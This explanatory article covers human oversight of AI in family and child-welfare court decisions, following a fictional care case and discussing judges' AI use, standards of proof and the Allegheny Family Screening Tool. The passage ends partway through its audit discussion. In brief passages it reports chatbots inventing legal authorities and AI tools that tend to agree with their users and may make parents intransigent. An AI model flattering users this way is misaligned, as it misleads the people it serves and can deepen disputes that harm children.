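# Human oversight of AI in family and child-welfare court decisions

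## How courts decide children's cases and where AI enters

Family courts decide whether a child may stay with their parents, where the child lives after the parents separate, and whether another family may adopt the child. Human oversight of AI in these cases means that people check what an AI system produces, correct it, and are accountable for the resulting decision. Most of these systems are either predictive risk models or generative AI. A predictive risk model uses past records to estimate how likely a child is to have a recorded event, such as a placement in foster care, and gives the user a risk score, expressed as a number or band. Generative AI turns speech into notes, summarizes long documents, and drafts statements and reports.

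Children come before these courts in two kinds of case. In care proceedings, called dependency cases in much of the United States, a public body (in England, the local council) asks the court for power to supervise a child's upbringing or take the child away. It must first prove that something has gone badly wrong. In England, this means showing that the child has suffered, or is likely to suffer, significant harm because of care that falls short of what one could reasonably expect of a parent. No such proof is needed in a custody dispute, where two parents, or a parent and a grandparent, disagree about where a child should live and whom the child should see. The judge has to settle the dispute even if nobody has done anything wrong. In *Improving children's lives*, a lecture to family justice professionals, Harker (2026) said that four in five private family cases in England and Wales have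 at least one party without a lawyer.

Both routes lead to the best interests standard, the legal test that makes the child's welfare the main or only consideration in the decision. The Children Act 1989, which governs these cases in England and Wales, makes welfare the court's "paramount consideration" and lists factors for judges to consider, including the child's wishes, the harm the child has suffered or risks suffering, the likely effect of a change, and how capable the parents are. The Act assigns no weights to these factors, so two careful judges can read the same file and reach different decisions without either having made a mistake. In a care case, the judge applies the test only after the council has proved harm, so the state may not take a child merely because a calmer or richer family would do better.

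In 2024 the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, a research body for England and Wales, could not say precisely how people in the family justice system were using AI, according to Legal Futures' *“No vision” on use of AI by family justice system*. In March 2026 Harker, the Observatory's director, told the Family Justice Council's conference that "Family courts are not AI-free spaces". The Observatory's briefing on the subject, updated that month, sorted the uses of AI by purpose: improving families' experience, saving administrative time, and supporting decisions. Sorting them by when they happen is more useful for oversight, and the easiest way to do that is to follow a case.

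### One care case, from first call to appeal

Callum, a fictional child, is four and lives with his mother in an English town. He has come to nursery twice in a month with bruises on his upper arms. A nursery worker calls the council's children's services line. In the United States, the call would go to a county or state hotline.

A social worker on the screening desk now has to decide whether to send someone or close the call. She has the nursery's account and whatever the council's records hold on the family. She may also see a risk score, which some American counties have given their call screeners. Social Work Today's *Could AI improve the experiences for those in the family justice system?* (2026), an account of the Observatory's briefing, cites a 2020 study in which machine-learning models built on English councils' data did not perform well by the researchers' own measures of success.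 No judge takes part in the screening decision, and if the social worker closes the call, no judge will hear about the bruises.

She sends a colleague, who visits the flat, talks to the mother, looks at the bedroom, and speaks to Callum alone. A few years ago he would have typed up his notes that evening. Now an app may record the conversation and generative AI may write it up. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes research by the law reform charity JUSTICE on such tools in councils. Nobody keeps the original audio, and a social worker giving evidence months later may struggle to recognise the AI's account of the meeting. The notes can also contain errors. Callum's mother says that she lost him for a minute in the supermarket. If the AI wrote that she "lost it with him", a court could think she had lost her temper.

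The council's lawyers decide they have enough evidence and apply for a care order. They file the social worker's statement, which draws on those notes, and set out the harm they mean to prove. The process moves faster when a child is in immediate danger. In *Re B*, Hesford (2026) gave judgment on a girl whose parents had brought her to hospital at eight months old with a fractured skull. Long before the court heard the full evidence, the police took her into protection, the council obtained an interim care order, and she went to foster carers. The target for finishing a care case is 26 weeks, but hers had reached week 64 with months still to go.

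Once the council applies, Callum gets a children's guardian, a social worker independent of the council who advises the judge on what would be best for him. English guardians work for Cafcass, the Children and Family Court Advisory and Support Service. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) maps 45 AI tools in or near the UK justice system. One of them is Scribe, a language-model program that Cafcass already uses to help draft documents in children's cases. The lawyers may also be using AI to search for case law.

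The judge will want to know whether Callum's mother could look after him safely with help, and whether an aunt could if she cannot. Experts answer these questions. In *Re B*, the court had reports from four medical specialists, as well as assessments of the parents by psychologists and an independent social worker. Experts use AI too. In *Cornwall County Council v M*, heard in September 2026, an independent social worker had used Microsoft's Copilot assistant on her parenting and kinship assessments. She told the court that she had used it in a limited way, and not for her professional analysis. The judge did not object to using Copilot for transcription, spelling and grammar. But some of the social worker's later reports suggest that it had helped with more than that. They still contained what appeared to be Copilot's own drafting remarks, including one that the new wording was "more likely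 to withstand cross-examination".

Callum's father lives elsewhere and wants the boy to live with him. Parents in English care proceedings can have a publicly funded lawyer, but he has fallen out with his and is writing his own statement with a chatbot. The best-known risk is that the chatbot will invent legal authorities. In *D (A Child) (Recusal)*, a 2025 Court of Appeal case, a mother without a lawyer relied on an AI-generated argument that mixed real cases with ones that did not exist. Solicitors Journal's *Does AI Help Or Hinder Litigants-in-Person in the Family Court?* reports that Lord Justice Baker thought it "entirely understandable" that she had turned to AI, but still held her to the ordinary duty of accuracy. Sargeant reports 64 recorded UK cases of poor AI use by May 2026, across all kinds of court, of which 37 came from people without lawyers.

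A witness statement prepared with AI is harder to check than a fake citation, which anyone can look up. *AI in the family courts*, a post by a family lawyer who blogs as julia507, passes on a report of a 2026 hearing in which a witness had prepared a statement with AI. After long questioning about how the tool had been used, the judge was still not clear what had happened. Chatbots may also change what parents want. *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from Natalie Byrom, who wrote a study of private technology in family justice for the Observatory, that these tools tend to agree with their users and so may make parents who came in good faith intransigent. This worry is strongest in custody disputes, where the hope is usually that the parents will settle.

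By the final hearing the papers may run to thousands of pages; the file in *Re B* passed 2,600. Some family judges would probably like AI to summarise files this long, and judges in other courts already use it that way. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, feeds the filings into an AI tool that produces a timeline and a list of each side's claims. An English tax tribunal judge has openly used Copilot to summarise the parties' documents, but not for any of the evaluation. Neither judge was deciding about a child, though the same method would be easy enough to use in a family case. A family judge can also watch witnesses give evidence, which is better than relying on paper alone. Hesford found it "extremely useful" to watch both parents give evidence when judging whether to believe them.

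The judge in Callum's case first decides whether someone hurt him and, if so, who. If the council has proved its case, the judge turns to Callum's welfare. He might go home under supervision, or to his aunt, or into foster care, or the judge might clear the way for adoption. The judge then has to explain these decisions in a written judgment. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, has described judges using AI to look for inconsistencies in their draft judgments. In *Re B*, Hesford used the judges' secure version of Copilot to turn the full judgment into two shorter, simpler versions for parents with learning difficulties. All the advocates thought these versions immensely useful.

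Reviews and appeals can follow a care order. An independent reviewing officer periodically checks whether the council is keeping to its plan for Callum, and software may again write the notes of these meetings. His mother can ask for permission to appeal. An appeal court normally works from the documents and a transcript, without hearing the witnesses again, so the transcript needs to be accurate. The courts service plans to test whether the government's own transcription AI is accurate enough for this work, according to *Government study will explore how AI transcripts can improve family court experience* in Today's Family Lawyer.

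### What the judge inherits

Most of the AI in Callum's case was used before the judge opened the file. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on the judge for human oversight, because a judge can examine only the material presented in court.

Suppose a high risk score led the social worker to visit Callum's home. The score may not appear anywhere in the court papers, yet it may have affected how hard the social worker looked and what he thought worth writing down. Or suppose the note about the supermarket was wrong because of an error in the transcript. The guardian and the psychologist both read the note and build on it. By the hearing, three professionals seem to agree that the mother loses her temper, and the judge may take this for corroboration even though all three relied on the same error.

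The mother's lawyer can cross-examine the social worker about what the mother really said, and the mother can give her own account. This helps only if someone suspects the note is wrong, and with the recording gone there is little to check it against. If a screener closed a call about a child, perhaps after seeing a low score, no judge can correct that decision.

People who write about oversight distinguish two arrangements by how closely a person watches the AI. With a human in the loop, a person checks and can change each AI output before anyone uses it, and makes the final decision. A good example for family judges is anonymisation, since courts must often hide the child's identity in a published judgment. *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports Birss's account of the process, in which the judge writes the judgment in the normal way, the AI suggests changes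 to conceal people's identities, and the judge accepts or rejects each suggestion.

In human-on-the-loop oversight, a person supervises the system as a whole but does not approve each output. The virtual agent on Cafcass's website comes close to this. It answers questions from a fixed body of information, around 2,500 a month in late 2024, and passes the user to a human adviser when it cannot answer. This level of oversight seems reasonable for a help page, but it would be a poor way to produce evidence about a parent.

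Neither term specifies which human is involved, or when. A social worker who approves his own machine-written notes is in the loop. So, in a sense, is the judge who reads them a year later, although only the social worker visited the family's flat.

### The position in late 2026

No court is known to let an AI system decide custody or removal. The clearest statements on this are British. Harker told the conference that no one was proposing to replace family judges with a machine. Sargeant notes that the Scottish courts service does not use AI for any form of judicial decision-making and is not considering it.

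The idea of AI replacing judges has some support in other areas of law. Harker described a speech in which the Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, argued that AI could do so in some cases. His example was assessing damages for personal injury, which might take a machine a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge might be two years. Even there he had reservations, including that no method yet exists for overturning an AI's decision. Public support seems to stop well before children's cases. In a 2025 survey of 4,100 people in the UK and the US, almost half were comfortable with AI helping to write a will or review a rental agreement, but only 17% accepted it for emotionally complex matters such as divorce, according to *Briefing paper spotlights AI benefits and risks in family justice system* in Today's Family Lawyer.

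Judges' known uses of AI are more modest. Judges in England and Wales have had Copilot since April 2025, and the uses Birss lists are transcription, anonymisation, checking drafts, and searching emails and files. Some courts have begun using AI transcription in civil and family cases. A separate pilot gives judges live transcripts during hearings, but the early results in the Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* come from the immigration tribunal.

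It is hard to tell from outside whether family judges use Copilot in other ways. According to Hilborne, Byrom complains that the known uses have emerged "piecemeal" through guidance, policy documents and speeches, and never through a published process. Byrom also points out that Microsoft advises against using Copilot in ways that could affect a person's legal status or rights. Taking a child from its parents directly affects both. Simplifying a finished judgment, as Hesford did, is probably consistent with Microsoft's advice, but it is much less clear whether summarising the evidence before the judge has decided is.

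## Why decisions about children are singled out

Microsoft's advice about legal status and rights would cover a parking appeal as much as an adoption, so the case for stricter control of AI in children's cases needs reasons specific to children. There are several, some much stronger than others. Courts and treaty drafters worked out most of them long before generative AI existed, when they were worried about overconfident officials and biased judges.

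### A loss that nobody can reverse

The argument from permanence is that some wrong decisions about children cannot be undone, and that a state should take more care over decisions it cannot reverse. The clearest legal statement of both points is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), which concerned how sure a court must be before it ends a parent's legal rights.

Officials in Ulster County, New York, took Tina Santosky from her parents in 1973 after incidents of neglect. They took her brother John about ten months later, and then Jed, who was three days old. In 1978 they asked the family court to end the parents' rights to all three children. New York law required only a "fair preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the neglect was more likely than not. The Santoskys lost under this standard, which courts also use to decide ordinary claims for money.

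The Supreme Court found this test unconstitutional by five votes to four. The majority weighed what the parents stood to lose, how likely the test was to produce a wrong decision, and what the state gained by keeping it. Ending parental rights was irreversible, whereas deportation, loss of citizenship and commitment to a psychiatric hospital can all be reversed, at least to a degree. In Jed's case, it made it very unlikely that he would ever know his parents. States would now need "clear and convincing" evidence to end parental rights. The majority did not consider this a heavy burden, since New York already required the same standard of evidence before suspending a driver's licence.

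Both sides in *Santosky* relied on an earlier opinion by Justice Harlan, who treated a standard of proof as a comparison between two kinds of mistake. To express this as a formula, let p be the probability that the parents are unfit, A the harm of wrongly ending a family, and B the harm of wrongly leaving its legal ties in place. The expected harm is (1 − p) × A if the court ends the parents' rights and p × B if it refuses. The court should therefore end them only when p exceeds A / (A + B). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is one half, which was New York's test. If wrongly ending a family is three times as bad, the threshold rises to three quarters. The Court never put a number on "clear and convincing", but the justices were in effect arguing about the sizes of A and B.

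Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, thought that wrongly preserving parental rights did about as much harm as wrongly ending them. He argued that a child whose ties to unfit parents survive by mistake either goes back to an abusive home or stays in foster care without a permanent family. He quoted figures for New York, where over half the children in this "temporary" care had been there for more than two years and over 30% for more than five. The majority answered that a mistaken refusal to end parental rights only preserved an "uneasy status quo", since the children were already in foster care and the judge could keep them there. The majority's argument seems stronger, because the county could try again after a refusal, as it had after its first petition failed in 1976, while the parents had no second chance after losing their rights.

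The balance looks different at the start of Callum's case. If a screener closes the case, Callum stays in the home where he may have got his bruises, and if the screener is wrong he could be badly hurt or killed. Either wrongly leaving him at home or wrongly removing him could do permanent harm, so permanence alone is no reason to prefer fewer removals at this stage.

Most court orders about children are not permanent. The Child Law Clinic at University College Cork traces a line of European human rights cases, starting in 1987, in which judges treat public care as a temporary measure that should end as soon as circumstances permit. Strictly speaking, then, the argument from permanence covers only adoption and the ending of parental rights. It extends to temporary orders if lost time counts as a permanent harm. If a mistake puts Callum in foster care from age four to six, a court can send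 him home, but it cannot give him back those two years. He may also have become attached to his foster carers, which gives the next judge a good reason to leave him with them. An interim order made in a hurry on thin evidence can therefore do much to determine the final one.

### The state against the family

In care proceedings, the body that wants to remove the child is better equipped than the parents. If a strong party can win a weak case, the argument goes, then someone independent must make the state prove its case. The US Supreme Court described this imbalance in detail in Santosky v. Kramer. An agency had no fixed limit on what it could spend on a case, and its lawyer was usually a specialist. Its caseworkers both investigated the parents and testified against them. Because the agency had custody of the child, it could also shape the events that it later relied on. The Santoskys,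 the parents in the case, claimed that the state had sought orders stopping their visits, even though the law would count a lack of contact against them.

Rehnquist said the majority portrayed the state as a "wealthy and powerful bully" and found nothing in the record to support that. New York gave poor parents a lawyer and had spent four years trying to reunite the family. He may have been right about Ulster County, but the majority's general description of the two sides' resources is hard to dispute. A predictive model or an AI drafting tool that only the agency can use would add to the agency's advantage.

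European law deals with the same imbalance through Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects family life. A state may interfere with family life only if the law allows it, the aim is legitimate and the step is necessary in a democratic society. Protecting a child counts as a legitimate aim. The necessity condition has become a test of proportionality, under which the interference must be no greater than the problem justifies. In *Olsson v. Sweden* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights called splitting up a family "an interference of a very serious order" and held that a child being better off in care is not enough to justify it. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2025)5* (2025), on care proceedings, treats removal as a last resort.

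The website Child Protection Resource explains proportionality to parents with examples. If a child is seriously injured at home and the parents cannot or will not say what happened, immediate removal is probably proportionate. For a less serious problem, the proportionate response may be a meeting about how to keep the child safe at home. In *H-W (Children)*, the UK Supreme Court considered whether a judge, before ordering three children into foster care, had to assess how likely sexual harm was, what its consequences would be, whether anyone could reduce the risk, and how the options compared for the children's welfare. Of these, a risk score can at most estimate the likelihood of harm.

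The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) addresses similar questions from the child's perspective. Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in every action concerning children, a slightly weaker standard than "paramount" in the English Act. Article 9 allows authorities to separate a child from unwilling parents only if this is necessary for the child's best interests. The decision must be open to judicial review, and all interested parties must have the chance to take part. The drafters plainly assumed that the judges would be human, and in 1989 they had no reason to specify it.

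### Who would notice a mistake

Three more reasons concern how likely somebody is to catch an error. The first is that children often cannot speak for themselves. A fair process lets the people it affects object, but Callum, at four, cannot read the social worker's notes or tell the judge that his mother never lost her temper in the supermarket. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives a child who can form views the right to express them in court, directly or through a representative, and to have them given weight according to the child's age and maturity. In England, Callum's guardian represents his interests. This is a good reason to require that a person meet the child and listen carefully, since a nine-year-old who asks to live with her father may be repeating what he told her to say. It is a weaker reason to require a human judge, who often relies on the guardian's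 account anyway.

Privacy is another difficulty. The public cannot usually attend family hearings in England and Wales, though accredited journalists can. Sir Geoffrey Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, described the transparency of hearings as critical to public scrutiny and confidence. If outside scrutiny is how courts' errors come to light, more errors will go unnoticed in courts that sit in private. The natural remedy is inspection, and an AI system is in one respect easier to inspect than a judge, because researchers could run a thousand invented cases through it and compare the answers. Vos accepts that people can track the outcomes of machine decisions, but he worries that they will find it increasingly hard to check the method behind them.

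The US Supreme Court observed that parents who face the loss of their rights are often poor, uneducated or from minority groups, which leaves their cases open to judgments "based on cultural or class bias". It also noted that the state had full access to public records about the family, though Rehnquist replied that the parents had it too. A family that relies on public services leaves more of these records than one that pays for private help, so an AI tool that draws on them has more information that could count against poorer parents. This is a strong reason to distrust the tool, but it does not show that a judge is safer, because the Court was worried about the judge's own bias. The majority thought the legal standards were so imprecise that they left unusual room for the judge's "subjective values".

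### Vos's spectrum

The best-known attempt to say which decisions machines should not make is in a lecture the same Master of the Rolls gave at Oxford in November 2024. *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (Vos, 2024) arranges the decisions that machines might take over along a spectrum. At one end are broadly mechanical decisions, such as the amount of a pension, a benefit or the damages for an injury. People may become fairly relaxed about leaving these to machines, especially if they can appeal to a human judge. Complex legal advice and ordinary judgments lie in the middle.

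The cases he called "peculiarly human" are at the far end. His first example was whether to remove a child from its parents. The others were whether to switch off life support, whether provocation makes a murder less serious, and how to sentence someone who pleads emotional mitigation. He thought most people would find it inconceivable that society would let a machine make such decisions, or perhaps even assist with them. These decisions depend on empathy, which machines do not have.

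Later in the same lecture, though, Vos predicted that AI would before long handle complex tasks, including ones that involve empathy, at least as reliably as people do. He meant this as a warning that, if nobody acts, AI will end up making or advising on even the most empathetic decisions. But the prediction weakens the argument that removal cases belong to humans because judges need empathy to decide them well. That argument would no longer hold once machines could decide the cases just as well without empathy.

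In a May 2025 speech, Vos withdrew his claim that people would never accept decisions about children from a machine, calling it "perhaps too unequivocal". He accepted that some people might prefer a machine to decide custody because it would take the emotion out. A father convinced that judges favour mothers might well be one of them. Vos also restated his point about empathy in a form that better performance cannot refute, saying that machines cannot actually have human emotions or show mercy, however well they imitate them.

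In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (October 2025) gave three reasons for hesitating over machine judgments: a judicial decision is everyone's last resort; machines will arguably never fully mimic human emotion, empathy and insight; and their decisions would reflect knowledge at one moment, without the development of human thought. The first applies as much to a dispute over a broken washing machine as to an adoption. The third has more force in family law than he gave it, because ideas about good parenting change. In the 1970s an English court could count a parent's homosexuality against them. A system that had learned from that decade's judgments and then decided every later case would have had no obvious way to stop doing the same.

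Vos added more reasons in two lectures in April 2026. *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (Vos, 2026) gave a first version, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026) set out five reasons two weeks later. According to the second lecture, human judges will surely still make the final appellate decisions about basic rights, and humans will develop legal principles as society changes. The lecture adds that people need time and other people's help to understand and accept what a machine has decided, that justice depends as much on confidence in the system as on precise outcomes, and that lawyers will still need to explain a complicated world.

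These are good reasons to expect that people will keep working in the justice system, but much weaker reasons for a human to decide Callum's case. If someone is helping a mother accept a machine's decision, the machine has already made it, and a machine could still decide first even with a right of final appeal to a judge.

The argument about confidence comes closest to identifying something special about children's cases. Vos suggested in 2025 that in end-of-life and children's cases, society's acceptance of the outcome and empathy with it may matter more than whether the court reached the right answer. Acceptance also has practical value, because separated parents have to carry out a custody order themselves, at every handover, for years. But it is an unreliable test of who should decide. Vos himself often mentions the irritable judges of earlier times, whose erratic decisions probably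 drew no more appeals than those of better-tempered judges today. People put up with a lot from courts, so if acceptance were enough, it would have justified letting those judges decide, and it would justify letting a machine decide as soon as people got used to one.

### What would make a human necessary

Much of the case for human judges in children's cases rests on how much is at stake. Put bluntly, the argument is this:

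1. A wrong decision about a child can do grave and sometimes permanent harm.
2. The graver the possible harm, the more it matters that the decision is right.
3. So a human must make the decision.

The third line does not follow from the other two, which support only the conclusion that whoever decides should be accurate. In *Santosky*, the US Supreme Court raised the standard of proof for ending parental rights because few state actions are so severe and irreversible. The case did not require the Court to consider who or what should apply that standard. If a machine made fewer mistakes than judges do, high stakes would be a reason to use the machine.

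Human judges do make mistakes, and the safeguards against those mistakes can fail. In *Soares de Melo v. Portugal*, the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a mother whose children the Portuguese courts had taken. According to a summary by Lexploria, a legal database, the courts had relied mainly on reports from earlier years and had ordered no independent psychological assessment. The mother had no lawyer in the family court, and when she appealed, the appeal court reproduced the first judge's decision word for word without an effective review.

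Judges can disagree even when they have considered a case carefully. *Strand Lobben v. Norway* concerned a boy adopted from foster care. In 2017 a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the mother's rights, with three judges dissenting. In 2019 a majority of 13 judges in the Grand Chamber found a violation (Skivenes, 2019). In the Santosky case, the couple had two more children after their first three went into care, and the state left both at home. When asked whether the parents were unfit to look after the older three but not the younger two, the county's lawyer said yes.

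Delay also does harm, as the 64 weeks in *Re B* suggest. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) pointed out that humans are prone to bias too, and warned against illogically holding AI to a different standard. He was defending lawyers' and judges' use of AI as a tool, but the warning applies here too. Anyone who wants a human judge therefore needs another reason, and there are a few possible ones.

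One reason is that nobody can show a machine to be accurate in these cases. Vos noted that judicial decisions do not always have a single right answer. A custody order is an extreme example, because no one ever sees the childhood that the child would have had in the other home. This is an equally serious objection to claims that machines decide such cases better than judges and to claims that judges decide them better, which leaves the question of who is entitled to decide.

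Another reason is consent. In Edinburgh, Vos argued that people should give up a human judicial decision only with fully informed consent, and after legislation. In Sydney, he described the right to a human decision, in family cases among others, as deeply entrenched in the constitution. Requiring consent works well for two companies that choose a machine to settle a building dispute, but it has an implication for care proceedings that Vos did not spell out. The child has the most to lose and is often too young to consent. The parents are not in a good position to consent for the child, since the case is about whether they can be trusted with the child's interests, and the council is on the other side. Under Vos's principle, a machine could therefore hardly ever decide a removal case. The principle still needs support, because it allows people to keep a human judge without explaining why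 a human judge is worth keeping.

The most convincing answer is that when the state breaks up a family, it owes the parents and the child not only a correct result but also a decision by someone who has listened to them, could have been persuaded, and is answerable for the outcome. Prisoners and patients have similar claims, but the claim is unusually strong here because the family did not choose the dispute, the child cannot walk away from it, and (as the next sections explain) the judge has to weigh goods that cannot be ranked from any record. Vos reported that experiments in some jurisdictions show machines giving equally compelling written reasons for opposite results, so Callum's mother could not learn from such reasons what had actually decided her case. Judges also rationalise, but a judge has sat through the hearing, and an advocate can try to change her mind before she rules.

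This is a moral premise, and the law supports it only in part. Article 6 of the European Convention guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal". Vos thinks an AI probably cannot be one, though he admits he can see both sides. He was not sure that Article 8 covers the question at all. Lord Briggs spoke at the same event as Vos in 2026 and, according to the law firm Morton Fraser MacRoberts (2026), said it was not democratic for lawyers to decide on everyone else's behalf that AI will replace lawyers and judges. That objection must also apply to lawyers who decide that AI will never replace them.

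If the family is owed a person who listens and answers for the decision, a signature on a machine's decision is not enough. Vos recounted a French administrative judge's concern that officials could comply with a ban on automated decisions by signing off a long list of decisions that a machine had prepared. Vos expects that judges faced with 1,000 decisions and little time would approve what the machine recommended. A judge who treated Callum's file that way would give his mother no more of a hearing than the machine did.

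### Holidays and child support

Family courts also settle much smaller questions, and some of the reasons for singling out children apply to these more than others. Suppose two separated parents agree about everything except who has their daughter for the first week of August. The order will last a week, and the parents can swap next year. The state is not trying to remove the child, and neither parent risks being found unfit. The girl may have a preference, and somebody should ask her. It matters a great deal that the parents accept the decision, but they might accept a machine's timetable more easily than a judge's, because neither would feel that a person had taken sides. If both parents agree to use the machine, and a judge is available if something goes wrong, it is hard to see what requiring a human decision would protect.

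Setting child-support payments is even more mechanical. Vos did not mention these payments, but they resemble the pensions and benefits he did mention. In Great Britain, a government service already calculates child support by formula for parents who cannot agree. Vos thinks it quite likely that people will accept machines settling small disputes at first instance, and child support looks like a sensible place to start.

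A minor dispute about children can depend on a serious question. A mother may say that the father has hit her and object to him having their daughter for a week in August. The court then has to decide whether he hit her and whether the daughter is safe with him at all. A support formula needs an income, and if a self-employed father declares very little but drives a new car, someone has to decide whether to believe him. Extra nights with one parent can also lower what that parent pays, and a series of modest changes to the timetable can end with the child living somewhere else. US court guidance that identifies unacceptable uses of AI therefore cannot be based on the label on the application form. The parents in the August dispute need a way to reach a judge as soon as one of them says she is afraid.

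## How a child-welfare risk score is built and what it predicts

Callum's case reached a judge because a social worker on the screening desk sent someone to look. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, screeners have seen a risk score when making that decision since August 2016. The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the best-documented tool of its kind. State law requires the county to investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse, so a call there about Callum's bruises would have led to a visit regardless of his score. The tool matters for reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, which screeners may close without a visit. These made up 82% of reports after the county introduced the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

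The county had a reasonable case for wanting help with screening. Screeners were supposed to search its databases for everything about a family, and a typical report took them 30 to 60 minutes. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), before the tool, screeners closed one in four of the cases that the model would have sent for investigation. They also investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, only 1% of which led to a foster placement within two years. This comparison slightly favors the model because it judges the screeners by the outcome the developers built the model to predict.

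### From county records to a number

Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describe how they built the second version of the tool, which replaced the first in late 2018. They used the county's data warehouse, which links different agencies' records on the same person. The records came from child welfare, the county jail, juvenile probation, public mental health and addiction services, and birth certificates. They began with 82,211 records, each covering one child in one report made between April 2010 and July 2014. They kept only the 45,801 that the county went on to investigate, so the training data excluded reports that screeners closed.

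Each record has 451 variables. Many describe earlier contact with the authorities, such as how many reports named the child in the past year or how many months a parent spent in jail. Others come from the birth certificate, including the mother's education and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the birth. The variables also include whether the call came in the morning.

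The developers built the model to predict whether a court would place the child outside the home within two years of the report. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again after screeners closed the case. The developers dropped this second target, partly because a high score could simply reflect repeated calls during a custody fight between relatives.

The developers then weighted the variables using LASSO, here a form of logistic regression that discards weak variables. The model multiplies a child's value on each variable (x₁, x₂, …) by that variable's weight (b₁, b₂, …), adds the results to a constant to get z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and converts z into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The fitting procedure finds weights that make p high for the children who entered care and low for the rest, subject to a penalty that grows with the total size of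 the weights. A variable that improves the fit by less than it adds to the penalty gets a weight of exactly zero. This left 126 of the 451 variables in the model.

The developers fitted the weights on about 70% of the records and tested them on the rest. The usual measure for such a test is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen child who entered care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The tool's AUC was 0.76 overall, 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others. Two methods more complicated than LASSO did about equally well, and the developers preferred LASSO partly because a simple set of weights is easier to run and check.

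Screeners see a score from 1 to 20 instead of the predicted probability. The developers rank the children by probability and divide the ranking into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%. The score is easy to misread because a high rank does not necessarily mean a high probability. In the test data, around 55% of the records with a score of 20 ended in a placement.

The screen shows one result for the whole report, based on the highest score of any child in it. Under the 2019 rules, if that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees the words "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number. The case then goes to investigation unless a supervisor overrides this with a written reason. If the highest score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the tool recommends closing the case. For all other reports, the screener sees the number on a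 bar that runs from green to red, and the decision is open. Under the first version, supervisors used the override to close more than a third of the highest-risk cases.

### Who may see the score

At first the county gave the score only to screeners and their supervisors. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that investigators did not get it, to avoid biasing them, and in 2019 the county confirmed that the courts had no access either. Apart from fairness, one reason to withhold the score is statistical. If investigators removed children partly because of a high score, those removals would later count as evidence that the score was right.

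The rule may have changed since. In 2019 the county thought that too many high-risk cases were still going without services, and it planned to explore whether managers who oversee investigations should see the score. Its current page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, does not mention who has access. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, recalled that a judge had once demanded a family's score. The county resisted because it did not want the number to influence the case, according to Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). Withholding the score keeps an easily misread figure out of the hearing, but it also prevents the judge from finding out whether a score is why the family got a visit.

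### Removal is not the same as harm

The county's current page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the developers trained the second version to predict placement. They used placement as a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the one people care about. Harm and placement overlap, but a child can suffer at home for years without anyone finding out, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe. A model trained on placements learns to rate children like the first as low risk and children like the second as high risk.

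The developers had few other outcomes to predict, because nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment and deaths are too rare to train a model on. Critics asked whether the tool just predicts how the child welfare system behaves. Allegheny County Department of Human Services answered that a judge decides on placements after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. This is a fair description of the final order, but the judge can rule only on families that the agency has investigated and brought to court, and much of the evidence comes from the agency's own staff.

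If placements are judges' decisions, as the county says, then the tool partly predicts what judges will do. A judge who relied on the score when deciding whether to remove a child would be relying on a prediction of her own ruling.

Hospital records provide better evidence that the score reflects something about children's lives, and not only about the agency. Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the county's data to records from Pittsburgh's main children's hospital. Compared with other children, those in high-risk reports had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for any injury and 1.46 times the odds of one for an abusive injury. Deaths and near-deaths also rose with the score, but they are so rare that each extra point was associated with only about 7 more per 100,000 children. The score is much better at predicting placement. Children with the high-risk label were about three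 times as likely to enter care as children without it.

The developers included cancer as a check, since maltreatment does not cause it, and found no strong link overall. But among children who were not Black, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report, compared with 1.60 times for abusive injury. The confidence interval for the cancer result was 1.16 to 2.43, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Something besides maltreatment, perhaps poor health or the way some families use hospitals, probably accounts for part of the pattern.

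### The dispute over what goes in

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a research nonprofit, obtained the county's data and the model's weights. Their 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, mainly argues that the developers presented their policy choices as technical ones.

The auditors' most concrete finding concerns disability. The second version of the tool had three variables about behavioural health, meaning treatment for mental illness or addiction. Many of these conditions count as disabilities in American law. The variables recorded whether the child had a history of treatment, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how long ago a parent had last used the services. The data cover only public services. The auditors found people in the records who matched on every variable except the alleged perpetrator's treatment history. Those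 with the history scored zero to three points higher, and three points can move a family from a score of 15 to the high-risk protocol. According to HRDAG, the US Department of Justice was also concerned about the tool's effect on disabled parents.

Other variables can never change. A parent who has ever been in the county jail keeps that record, even without a conviction. In the data, 65% of reports about Black households included someone with a jail record, compared with 40% of reports about other households.

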